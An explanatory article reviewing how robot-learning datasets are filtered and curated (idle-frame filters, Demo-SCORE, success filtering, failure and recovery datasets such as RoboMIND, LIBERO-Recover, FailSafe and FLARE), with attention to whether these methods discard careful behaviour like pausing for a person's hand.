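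They also found that automated checks catch some faults much better than others. When they gave a vision-language model the whole rulebook and asked whether a video should pass, it either rejected too many good recordings or missed most of the bad ones, depending on how they presented the video. Narrow checks for specific visible faults worked better. For the first-person videos, simple measurements caught nearly all the slow ones, but catching illogical demonstrations, such as spraying a knife instead of sharpening it, required understanding the whole video. A rough grip is probably also hard to catch, since the motion, lighting and length can all look normal. Choghari and colleagues want a person to confirm every automated rejection of a robot demonstration. This helps with rough handling only if that person has a rule about it.

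### Could a collision look like a sensor fault?

After people have reviewed the episodes, software can look for errors in the numbers. Ye and colleagues converted recordings from six dataset families, including ABC-130K and AgiBot World Beta, to one format and released them as DataPyramid. The collection has 10,208 hours of real and simulated robot motion. Their software marks 135 of those hours, or 1.3%, as invalid:

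| Check | Hours marked |
|---|---:|
| Sudden changes in velocity or acceleration | 27.2 |
| Joint readings that don't match the recorded hand position | 92.5 |
| Extreme values | 8.3 |
| Commands and motion in different directions | 8.8 |

Some frames fail more than one check, so the rows don't add up to the total. All the marked frames stay in the released files, where anyone can inspect them, and a field lets users skip them.

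A collision might trigger the first check, which flags a change in motion larger than

$$q_{0.99} + 10\,(q_{0.99}-q_{0.01})$$

$q_{0.99}$ and $q_{0.01}$ are the 99th and 1st percentiles for that joint in that part of the collection. If they are percentiles of the absolute change, $q_{0.01}$ is close to zero and the limit is about 11 times the 99th percentile.

Suppose a joint turning at 1 radian per second hits something and stops within one frame at 30 frames per second, an acceleration of 30 radians per second squared. If the dataset's 99th percentile acceleration is 5, the limit is 55 and the frame passes. In a smoother dataset with a 99th percentile of 2, the limit is 22 and the software flags the frame. The same collision is therefore more likely to be filtered out of a smooth dataset than a rough one. An operator who stops the arm just as suddenly to avoid hitting someone's hand would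 produce the same acceleration.

The check for extreme values uses a similarly wide margin around the normal range. If applied to joint positions, it would mostly catch impossible readings, because a collision doesn't move a joint far outside its usual range.

The direction check compares the commanded and measured motion of the arm's joints. It skips joints moving slower than 0.01 radians per second, so pressing the arm against a table can pass the check because the arm hardly moves. The check could flag an arm that bounces back from a hard surface, or one that a person pushes away while the operator is still steering it towards them, but only if at least two joints are moving and the disagreement remains after smoothing over five frames.

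These checks mostly don't measure how carefully the task is done. They also skip stationary periods, so filtering keeps the moments when the robot waits. Ye and colleagues don't claim that removing the marked frames produces better policies.

*From Pixels to Actions* (2026) describes another set of numerical checks, for a training mixture that includes DROID, RH20T and Open X-Embodiment. One of its rules hides any joint or hand reading that stays constant throughout at least 90% of a dataset's episodes. Such a reading usually comes from a part the robot doesn't use. But if operators bent the robot's waist only to lean away from people, and did so in 5% of episodes, this rule would hide the waist's movement.

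### What happens to a two-second wait

Idle-frame filters affect careful behaviour more directly, because they remove moments when the robot isn't moving. *FAST* (2025), which introduces a way of encoding robot actions, applies a mild one to DROID. It trains only on successful episodes and removes time steps in which every action value is zero. Such time steps usually occur when an operator moves the handheld controller back to a comfortable position.

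In September 2025, openpi's *make new droid idle filter default* (2025) made a stricter filter the default in Physical Intelligence's public training code. The filter keeps only stretches of recording that last at least 16 frames, about one second, and contain no more than seven idle frames in a row. The limit is seven because most DROID policies carry out the first eight actions of each prediction. If the training examples never contain eight idle actions in a row, the policy is less likely to get stuck standing still.

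The filter keeps a pause only if it lasts less than half a second. If someone reaches in front of the gripper and the operator waits for two seconds, the filter removes all 30 idle frames, at 15 frames per second. If the operator then creeps forward for two thirds of a second and stops again for the person's other hand, the filter removes that movement too, because ten frames are too few to keep.

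After filtering, the policy trains on the arm moving before the hand arrives and after it leaves, but sees little or none of the waiting in between. The policy may well keep moving when it encounters a hand. The retreat that HABIT requires is more likely to be kept because the arm is moving, at least if the retreat is part of a long enough stretch of motion.

Training with this filter doesn't change the public DROID files, because the code uses a separate list of frames to sample. A researcher can compare that list with the videos to see which pauses the filter removes. The missing frames are harder to trace in a filtered copy of the dataset. The version in *MolmoAct2*, which uses the same idle filter, averages 238 frames per episode, while successful episodes in NVIDIA's unfiltered conversion average about 324. This gap suggests that the filter removes roughly a quarter of the frames, although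 the two versions contain different episodes. DreamZero's filtered release averages about 254 frames per episode, based on the totals in *iWAM* (2026). Nobody seems to have counted how many of the missing frames showed an operator waiting for someone.

*SCAP* (2026) describes an even stricter rule. It removes every step in which no joint moves by more than 0.0001 radians and the gripper opening changes by less than 0.1 mm, however short the pause. It then joins the remaining frames, so the action before a pause leads straight to the position after it. In the reaching-hand example, the hand would be in the way in one frame and gone in the next. This probably does little harm in the study's few block-building tasks, but the rule would be a bad choice for a shared table.

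### Why developers remove pauses anyway

According to openpi's *Training on DROID*, filtering DROID significantly improves policies, though the guide gives no figures. It attributes many of the idle frames partly to the virtual-reality controls. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) found that operators often pause just before a difficult movement, such as grasping a glass. A policy that learns these pauses can stop there and never continue.

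The same experiments suggest that removing pauses and small movements needs careful tuning, because it can make a policy less precise. Chen and colleagues instead left the pauses in the data, detected when the robot got stuck, and nudged the arm back towards its starting position. This raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points on simulated ALOHA tasks and by 15 to 35 points when a real robot hand inserted a connector. But the same nudge would also restart a robot that had stopped for a person.

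Speeding up a demonstration can make the trained policy fail when the task requires waiting. In one task in *ESPADA* (2025), a robot must stay still until a conveyor belt brings an object within reach. DemoSpeedup, a method that shortens demonstrations, often classified the wait as unimportant, and its policy succeeded in one of 20 attempts. ESPADA uses a description of the scene and the changing distance to the object to identify the wait as important, and it succeeded in 18 or 19. A person's hand could serve as a similar cue.

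Researchers training agents to play video games have tried opposite rules about pauses. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), removing pauses of three or more frames worked best. *CrafterDojo* (2025) removes pauses shorter than 20 steps and keeps the longer ones, except when the character is asleep, because players sometimes wait behind a stone for an enemy's arrows to stop. This rule led to a game score of 97.7, against 95.5 for keeping every pause, but there was no comparison with removing them all. During a long pause on a robot, the operator could be adjusting the headset, so length alone isn't a good guide to why the operator paused.

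Retiming can remove slow movement from a dataset without cutting any frames. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) changes the timing of DROID recordings to match the pace of people using handheld grippers. The arm becomes 1.57 times as fast near grasps and releases and 1.28 times as fast in between, because teleoperators slow down more around grasps. If they slow down partly to be careful, the method speeds up those careful movements too.

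*Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) gives a reason to keep some slow movement. When operators deliberately slowed down to line things up near contact, success rose to 75%, mostly because the recordings contained more small corrections. Developers who want a fast robot can still keep these recordings by using opentau, another training library, which ranks episodes by length within each task and adds a speed label to each one.

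### Demo-SCORE: keeping what works for the robot

Other methods choose whole episodes according to how they affect a policy. Re-Mix changes the weight of entire datasets or scenes, whereas Demo-SCORE chooses among individual demonstrations of one task. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, developed it because a strategy that works for a human operator can fail when a robot copies it. Their method starts with successful demonstrations and assumes that somebody has already thrown out the failures. It has five steps:

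1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run several versions of that policy, saved at different points in training, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. For each saved version except the last, train a small network to estimate from the robot's proprioception whether an attempt will succeed. Keep the network that does best on attempts by the last version.
4. Use that network to score every moment of the original demonstrations, and average the scores within each one.
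5. Discard demonstrations that score below the network's average on the attempts used to train it, then train a policy on the rest.

For example, suppose that threshold is 0.6. If demonstrations that approach a strawberry from the side average 0.8 and those that approach from above average 0.4, Demo-SCORE keeps only the side approaches. In the real strawberry task, it also tended to discard approaches from above.

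On a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, the average success rate rose from 79.9% with all the demonstrations to 94.4% with the selected ones. Adding the policy's own successful attempts to the training data, without discarding any demonstrations, reached 88.2%. On four real ALOHA tasks with 30 trials each, Demo-SCORE improved success by 15 to 40 percentage points. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the rate of complete success rose from 0% to 20%.

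Demo-SCORE favors careful demonstrations when careless strategies are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator who drops a spoon into a rack from above. A robot copying this would probably miss more often than one that lowers the spoon into place. But if the robot tends to drop strawberries when it holds them gently and succeeds when it squeezes them, Demo-SCORE may keep the firm grips and discard the gentle ones. The experiments didn't measure squeezing or bruising.

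The scoring network also has no images or force readings, so it can't distinguish a firm grip on a stiff glass from a gentle one, or detect that the arm retreated because somebody reached in. If the policy often ran out of time after similar retreats, the network would give those positions a low score.

Demo-SCORE doesn't directly penalise slow episodes, because it averages over time steps. But it narrows the range of situations in the data, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for the final stage of training rather than the broad first stage. The original files remain available unless a laboratory publishes only the selected set.

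### Selecting by phase

A careless act often takes up only a small part of an episode, so it might seem better to judge each phase separately. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, tested this on three simulated tasks of picking up an object and moving it. Each training set had 80 demonstrations. In 64 of them, the gripper opened too early while lifting the object. Bedi compared three ways of ranking the demonstrations and kept the top 60 each time. The table gives average success over five training runs, with 30 trials per run:

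| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean demonstrations only | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| One measure for the whole episode | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| One measure, applied within each phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| A different measure for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
| No filtering | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |

Choosing a different measure for each phase was never the best option. According to Bedi, this is because only the lifting phase contained useful information about the early release, and averaging it with scores from three normal phases diluted it. A filter for gentleness could have the same problem. If it averaged the force at contact with the smoothness of the approach, a hard knock after a smooth approach could still score well.

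The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Success on Task 2 ranged from 0% to 100% across training runs of the same method. With only 16 clean demonstrations, any set of 60 must contain at least 44 bad ones, so it is hard to see why filtering raised success on Task 1 from 10.7% to 92.0%. The paper's table also shows that every phase had the same best measure in two tasks, although Bedi writes that none did.

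The measures themselves could cause filters to discard careful behaviour. Some rank unusual episodes low, and a sudden retreat from somebody's hand is unusual in most datasets. Another rewards smooth motion, and a sudden retreat is not smooth. In an earlier study, Bedi found that five of seven measures detected bad demonstrations almost perfectly by picking up differences in episode length. Bedi therefore cut every recording to the same length before scoring it, since a filter meant to measure quality may otherwise measure only length.

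### The case for removing failures

Bedi's results also show why developers filter demonstrations. On Tasks 1 and 3, policies trained on clean demonstrations succeeded in more than 90% of trials, while policies trained on the mixture succeeded in fewer than 14%. Behaviour cloning doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct actions, so if the robot drops the object in most demonstrations, the policy learns to drop it. Recording more demonstrations with the same mixture wouldn't help.

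There is a mathematical argument too. By Bayes' rule, keeping only successful attempts changes the probability of each action to

$$\pi_{+}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the original data contains action $a$ in situation $s$. Actions that lead to success more often than average become more common. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that this is the largest improvement available within a certain distance of the original behaviour, and that the data sets this distance automatically. A developer who deletes failures is therefore doing something principled, even without knowing why each attempt failed.

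Keeping only successful episodes improves a dataset only in what the operator or reviewer counts as success, and that definition can favour either gentle or hard grips. Suppose operators placing glasses in a rack grip gently in half their attempts and hard in the other half, and succeed in 80% of the gentle attempts and 95% of the hard ones. Keeping only the successes lowers the share of gentle grips from 50% to about 46%. If success also required an undamaged glass, and hard grips cracked a fifth of the glasses that reached the rack while gentle grips cracked none, hard grips would succeed only 76% of the time. The gentle share would then rise to about 51%.

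### Five attempts to put a glass in a rack

A small invented dataset shows how these rules can combine:

| Episode | What happens | Length | Label |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | The robot sets the glass down gently. | 20 s | Success |
| 2 | The robot bangs the glass into the rack and chips the rim. | 12 s | Success |
| 3 | The arm backs away from a person's hand, and the operator stops with the glass still on the table. | 25 s | Failure |
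| 4 | The arm knocks the glass onto the floor. | 9 s | Failure |
| 5 | The arm waits two seconds for a hand to pass, then sets the glass down gently. | 28 s | Success |

A success-only filter keeps episodes 1, 2 and 5, including the one in which the glass was chipped, and removes the careful retreat. The share of careful episodes rises from three in five to two in three because the filter also removes the episode in which the glass broke. But the number of episodes in which the robot yields to a person falls from two to one.

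An idle-frame filter like openpi's then removes the two-second wait from episode 5, so no example of yielding remains. If the developer instead keeps only successes shorter than 25 seconds, episodes 1 and 2 remain, and half the training data shows the robot chipping a glass. A rule excluding any episode that shows human hands would have removed episodes 3 and 5 at the start.

Filtering by damage, as OopsieVerse does, keeps episodes 1, 3 and 5. This preserves both examples of yielding, but episode 3 could also teach the policy to leave the glass on the table. Training on the retreat and cutting the unfinished ending would be better, but someone has to watch the episode and mark where the useful part stops.

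## Datasets that keep failures and demonstrate recovery

A dataset that keeps failed episodes doesn't necessarily show a robot how to recover. If a cup slips while the robot is putting it on a shelf and the operator gives up, the failed episode shows how the cup fell but not how to pick it up. If the operator tightens the grip in time and finishes the task, the correction becomes part of a successful episode, usually without a label that would make it easy to find. An operator can also record a recovery episode, which starts with the cup already on its side and shows the robot setting it upright. Nearly all of that episode shows behaviour the robot needs after a slip.

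Recordings of failure and recovery have long been uncommon. *FINO-Net* (2020) reported that large manipulation datasets ignored failures, and introduced a collection of failed attempts at pushing, pouring and moving objects. The collection includes sound, which could reveal a breakage that the cameras miss. Ye and colleagues still list failure and recovery recordings among the data that robotics lacks.

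### How a small mistake grows

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only on situations that operators reached. After a mistake, the policy may face a situation that none of them did, where it is more likely to make another. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much this can cost:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of an attempt with $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The operator is $\pi^*$ and the cloned policy is $\hat\pi$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is how often the policy chooses a different action from the operator, averaged over situations that the operator reaches. The policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, with an average probability of at most $\varepsilon$ each. In the worst case it never recovers, so that mistake can add up to $T$ to the total cost.

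A 20-second task at 15 steps per second has 300 steps. If the operator never goes off course and the policy errs in 0.1% of steps, the robot can be expected to spend at most $300^2 \times 0.001 = 90$ steps off course. For a task twice as long, the limit is 360 steps out of 600. But if the policy could always get back on course within 10 steps, and erred no more often in unfamiliar situations, the limit for the 20-second task would fall to $300 \times 0.001 \times 10 = 3$ steps. A fairly small number of demonstrated recoveries could therefore help a lot, provided they cover the mistakes the policy makes.

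The bound describes the worst case, and many small errors do no harm. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains why some errors are hard to recover from. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position closely tracks the progress of the task. When the task is to put a bowl on a plate, for example, the arm is always holding the bowl when it reaches the plate, so a policy can learn to treat that position as a sign that it has the bowl. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated robot that misses a black bowl and moves its empty gripper towards the plate anyway.

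### RoboMIND: failures with a reason attached

*RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) includes about 5,000 failed episodes and 107,000 successful ones. All the failures come from real robots, but about 30,000 of the successes come from a simulator, so failures make up roughly 6% of the real-robot episodes. The paper's comparison table marks DROID and RH20T as having no failure data, although both projects kept thousands of unsuccessful episodes. RoboMIND is more distinctive for describing what went wrong in each failed episode.

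Reviewers find the failures by watching the videos. They first look for technical problems such as missing frames. Then they go through each recording frame by frame or in slow motion, and note when any of these eight faults occurs:

- unnecessary contact with objects
- a collision before grasping
- repeated grasping after a miss
- incorrect placement
- jerky or interrupted motion
- a shaking arm
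- a distorted image
- a gripper outside the picture

An operator could put a plate in the right place and still fail the inspection for unnecessary contact or an early collision, such as bumping a cup on the way. Rejecting that episode should make the remaining data gentler, and labeling the failure gives researchers an example of careless motion that they would miss if the episode were labeled a success.

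The inspection rejects episodes with repeated grasping, even though an operator who misses an egg, opens the gripper and tries again has demonstrated a recovery. The 107,000 accepted episodes should therefore contain few corrected misses. If the rejected recordings go into the failure set, a classifier trained to separate failures from successes could even learn to treat trying again as a sign of failure.

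The descriptions of causes also involve some guessing. In one example, a plate slips out of a rack after the arm misses the slot. The paper suggests the operator couldn't see well or interfered. In another, a gripper opens and drops a carrot, presumably because the operator triggered it by accident. A reviewer can see the carrot fall but may not be able to tell from the video why the gripper opened.

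Wu and colleagues suggest training failure detectors on the failures, finding usable segments in them, or using them as negative examples in reinforcement learning. The imitation methods they benchmark would copy failures as well as successes.

The same group's next dataset comes with a policy that can make this distinction. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMIND 2.0*, collected 310,000 two-armed episodes on six kinds of robot and list failure modes among the kinds of variety they cover. They trained the low-level part of their system, MIND-2, by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without making new attempts. They describe the policy as imitating successful behaviour while avoiding failure modes. The method estimates an action's advantage $A$, meaning how much better it is than the usual action in that situation. In the standard form, each action then receives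 a training weight of

$$w = e^{A/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37, so the better action counts about seven times as much. A failed episode mainly tells the policy which actions to copy less. It doesn't supply the missing recovery.

MIND-2 outperformed ordinary imitation policies at tidying tableware, helping at a supermarket checkout and sorting materials. But it also has a separate planner that divides the task into steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the failure data contributed. How it treats rough handling would depend on whether the reward covers more than finishing the task.

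### LIBERO-Recover: 3,184 human recoveries

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark on which the best policies now succeed in nearly every attempt. Liu and colleagues ran six policies on the benchmark's 130 tasks and collected the failures that occurred naturally. A vision-language model located the failure in each video and proposed a correction, and four experienced robot operators checked the model's labels. The resulting test has 2,178 failed states.

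For training, four operators used a SpaceMouse to record 3,184 recoveries from 413 other failed states, or about eight per state. The recoveries averaged ten seconds. The operators had the written instruction and the disrupted scene, but not the actions that would have completed the task normally.

Liu and colleagues divide the test by how much the robot has to put right. The table averages their results over the four groups of LIBERO tasks:

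| What the robot has to do | Average of six policies | Best policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeat the action, such as a missed grasp | 33% | 48% |
| Change the action to suit a moved object | 22% | 26% |
| Restore an object before continuing | 14% | 16% |
| Clear or restore the surroundings | 3% | 5% |

OpenVLA-OFT, which has the best result in three of the four rows, succeeds in 97% of ordinary LIBERO attempts. The exact recovery rates warrant some caution because six non-zero results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 match to the decimal place, which suggests a copying error. Half of the trials also begin with the gripper fully closed, an unusual position that makes the task harder. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gap between ordinary success and recovery.

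Policies recovered less often when they carried out more actions before using new images. Liu and colleagues tested 4 to 32 actions, or 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. A robot that continues for 1.6 seconds after missing a bowl has more time to push it into a worse position.

Training on the human recoveries helped only a little. Liu and colleagues combined them with LIBERO's ordinary demonstrations, so that recoveries made up about a third of the episodes:

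| Policy | Recovery, before | Recovery, after | Ordinary tasks, before | Ordinary tasks, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

The paper's text gives 20.8% as OpenVLA-OFT's starting recovery rate, but its detailed results average 23.0%, so the improvement was about half as large as the text implies. The second round of training also left the vision encoder unchanged, so the two versions differed in more than their data, and the small gains may underestimate how much a model can learn from the recoveries.

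The results give little sign that policies trained on recoveries rescue more of their own ordinary attempts, as Liu and colleagues had hoped they would. This suggests that a policy needs to detect that something has gone wrong as well as recover from it. A recovery demonstration begins after the failure, so it doesn't show an operator noticing the slip and changing plan. Corrections inside successful episodes do include that change, which is a good reason to keep RoboMIND's repeated grasps.

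### FailSafe: corrections without an operator

A simulator can generate corrections much faster than people can demonstrate them. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) takes a planned motion that completes a task and spoils one stage by shifting or rotating the gripper or making the arm stand still. If the task then fails, the software looks for a movement that takes the arm from the spoiled path to a suitable point on the original one. It replays the attempt with that movement added and keeps the correction only if the task now succeeds.

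This produced 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for three tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. Lin and colleagues used them, together with examples of normal motion, to train a vision-language model that assists a separate robot policy. Every ten steps, the assistant checks for a failure and can move the arm itself before returning control. Each result below covers 75 simulated runs:

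| Policy | Success alone | Success with FailSafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% |

OpenVLA completed 17 more runs with help, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. π0-FAST completed only three more, so it may not have benefited. The assistant also raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with unfamiliar objects from 53.3% to 70.7%.

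FailSafe can correct an arm before it reaches the object, which could keep it from knocking the object or missing the grasp. Lin and colleagues restrict where corrections can end to reduce the risk of the gripper hitting the object. They acknowledge that the method corrects the arm's motion and doesn't yet handle errors involving the object itself. FailSafe can bring a gripper back to a cube, for instance, but it has no examples of setting a fallen cup upright.

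In about 26,000 of the pairs, or a fifth, standing still counts as the failure and the correction is an instruction to move on. Like the nudge that Chen, Brakel and colleagues gave to stuck robots, these corrections could also push forward an arm that is waiting for a person's hand to pass. Adding scenes in which the robot pauses for a hand could help the assistant learn the difference between being stuck and waiting.

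### FLARE: trying again or putting things right

*FLARE* separates failures that leave the objects usable from those that disturb the scene. The robot can retry after a missed grasp, but if it has knocked over a cup, it first has to put the cup upright.

Zhao and colleagues teach retrying by generating demonstrations in which the arm moves to a random position between two stages of a task, then returns and continues. They exclude the random movement from training but keep the return, so the policy learns to continue from many positions without learning to move away at random. The return follows a direct path, with no planner to avoid obstacles. That may be acceptable with a few blocks on a table, but it could teach an arm to knock over glasses on a shelf.

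For resets, a multimodal language model uses videos of failed attempts to identify which object needs attention. People demonstrate each reset about 20 times in simulation, and software turns these demonstrations into 500 varied examples. While the robot works, a language model monitors it and switches to the appropriate reset skill if necessary.

Averaged over nine simulated tasks, FLARE succeeded in 84.0% of trials, compared with 72.2% for π0.5, the policy on which it builds. Zhao and colleagues also tested parts of the method on two versions each of a coffee-making task and an assembly task:

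| Method | Average success on the four versions |
|---|---:|
| π0.5 alone | 60.5% |
| Retry training only | 70.0% |
| Reset skills only | 65.5% |
| Both | 73.5% |
| Both, with a person choosing the reset | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement came from retrying, which needs no demonstrations of a disturbed scene. The reset skills succeeded in 84% of trials with the coffee machine's lid and 88% with a T-shaped block, but in only 24% with a coffee pod and 20% with a U-shaped block. A fallen pod is hard to grasp and turn upright with a simple gripper, so more demonstrations alone may not solve that problem.

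On a real robot, success rose from 62.5% to 75.0% in block stacking and from 45.0% to 55.0% in block insertion. With 40 trials per task, these gains are only five and four extra successes, which could be due to chance. None of the tests measured how hard the robot pressed while retrying.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Commercial laboratories also use failures and corrections. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by operators. The operator watches the robot and can take control when it makes a mistake. These corrections address compounding error more directly than extra perfect demonstrations, because they start from situations the policy produced.

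After each attempt, somebody labels the outcome. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain before the task succeeds, and expresses them as a negative number. Its predictions help to judge the recorded actions through their advantage:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the predicted value of the robot's observation at step $t$, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $N$ is the number of steps under review. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. If the task is predicted to take 100 more steps, and ten steps later the prediction is 80, the advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$. If the robot instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 160, the advantage is $-10 - 160 + 100 = -70$.

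RoboMIND 2.0's method gives bad actions less weight, whereas Amin and colleagues train on all the actions and add an input that marks each one as good or bad. Developers can then set that input to "good" when the robot is working. On some of the hardest tasks, training on the robot's experience more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

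These are strong results for finishing tasks, but a value function based on time can penalise waiting. Suppose the robot in the example pauses for 30 steps while a person reaches past it, and the predicted number of remaining steps is still 100 afterwards. The advantage is −30, so the method may mark the pause as bad. The penalty largely disappears if the value function can predict the delay when a hand is in the way, but this requires training recordings in which robots or operators waited for people and then finished. A separate penalty for contact would more directly discourage the robot from pushing past.

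Operator corrections could also contain careful behaviour that success labels don't record. An operator who sees a paper cup bending can take over and loosen the grip before the cup collapses. This would become a convention in the dataset only if operators intervened for rough handling as consistently as they do for missed grasps.

### Stopping, releasing pressure and leaving things alone

Sometimes the best recovery is to leave the task unfinished. If a drinking glass breaks, the robot should probably stop, keep its gripper away from the pieces and wait for a person. The datasets and methods above make little allowance for this response.

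LIBERO-Recover excludes the broken glass because it counts a state as a recoverable failure only if the robot can still reach the original goal. FailSafe's software would discard a movement that backed safely away from the glass, since the task would still fail. FLARE's monitor chooses between continuing the task and resetting an object, and no reset skill can repair the glass. In the training method for $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, stopping early would look like a failed attempt unless the developers labeled the outcome differently. RoboMIND could contain a recording of an operator stopping after a breakage, but its fault labels would describe the accident without marking the operator's response as correct.

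LIBERO-Recover's tests can't properly check whether a policy releases pressure before trying again. If a position-controlled arm is pushing a jammed drawer, a careful operator would bring the commanded position back before another attempt, and an ALOHA-style recording would show the gap between the commanded and actual positions closing. LIBERO-Recover's setup removes the built-up push before the policy takes over, because it moves the controller's target to the arm's current position. It also fully opens or closes the gripper, which removes the original squeeze on an object.

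A force limit or a separate safety controller could handle some of these cases without demonstrations, but the robot still has to recognise which response is needed. Ordinary failed episodes could be especially useful for teaching this, because a detector can learn what a broken glass looks like even if nobody demonstrates how to fix it. In FLARE's tests, the language model correctly separated retries from resets in 88% of the coffee cases and 96% of the assembly cases. Developers could add "stop and call a person" as a third choice and test it the same way.

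The datasets would also need to record what happens after the decision. Operators could begin with a jammed drawer, a cracked egg or a spill, and demonstrate opening the gripper, backing away or leaving the scene untouched. Each episode would need one label for whether the task finished and another for whether the robot ended safely. With only the first label, leaving broken glass alone would be marked the same as dragging it across the table.
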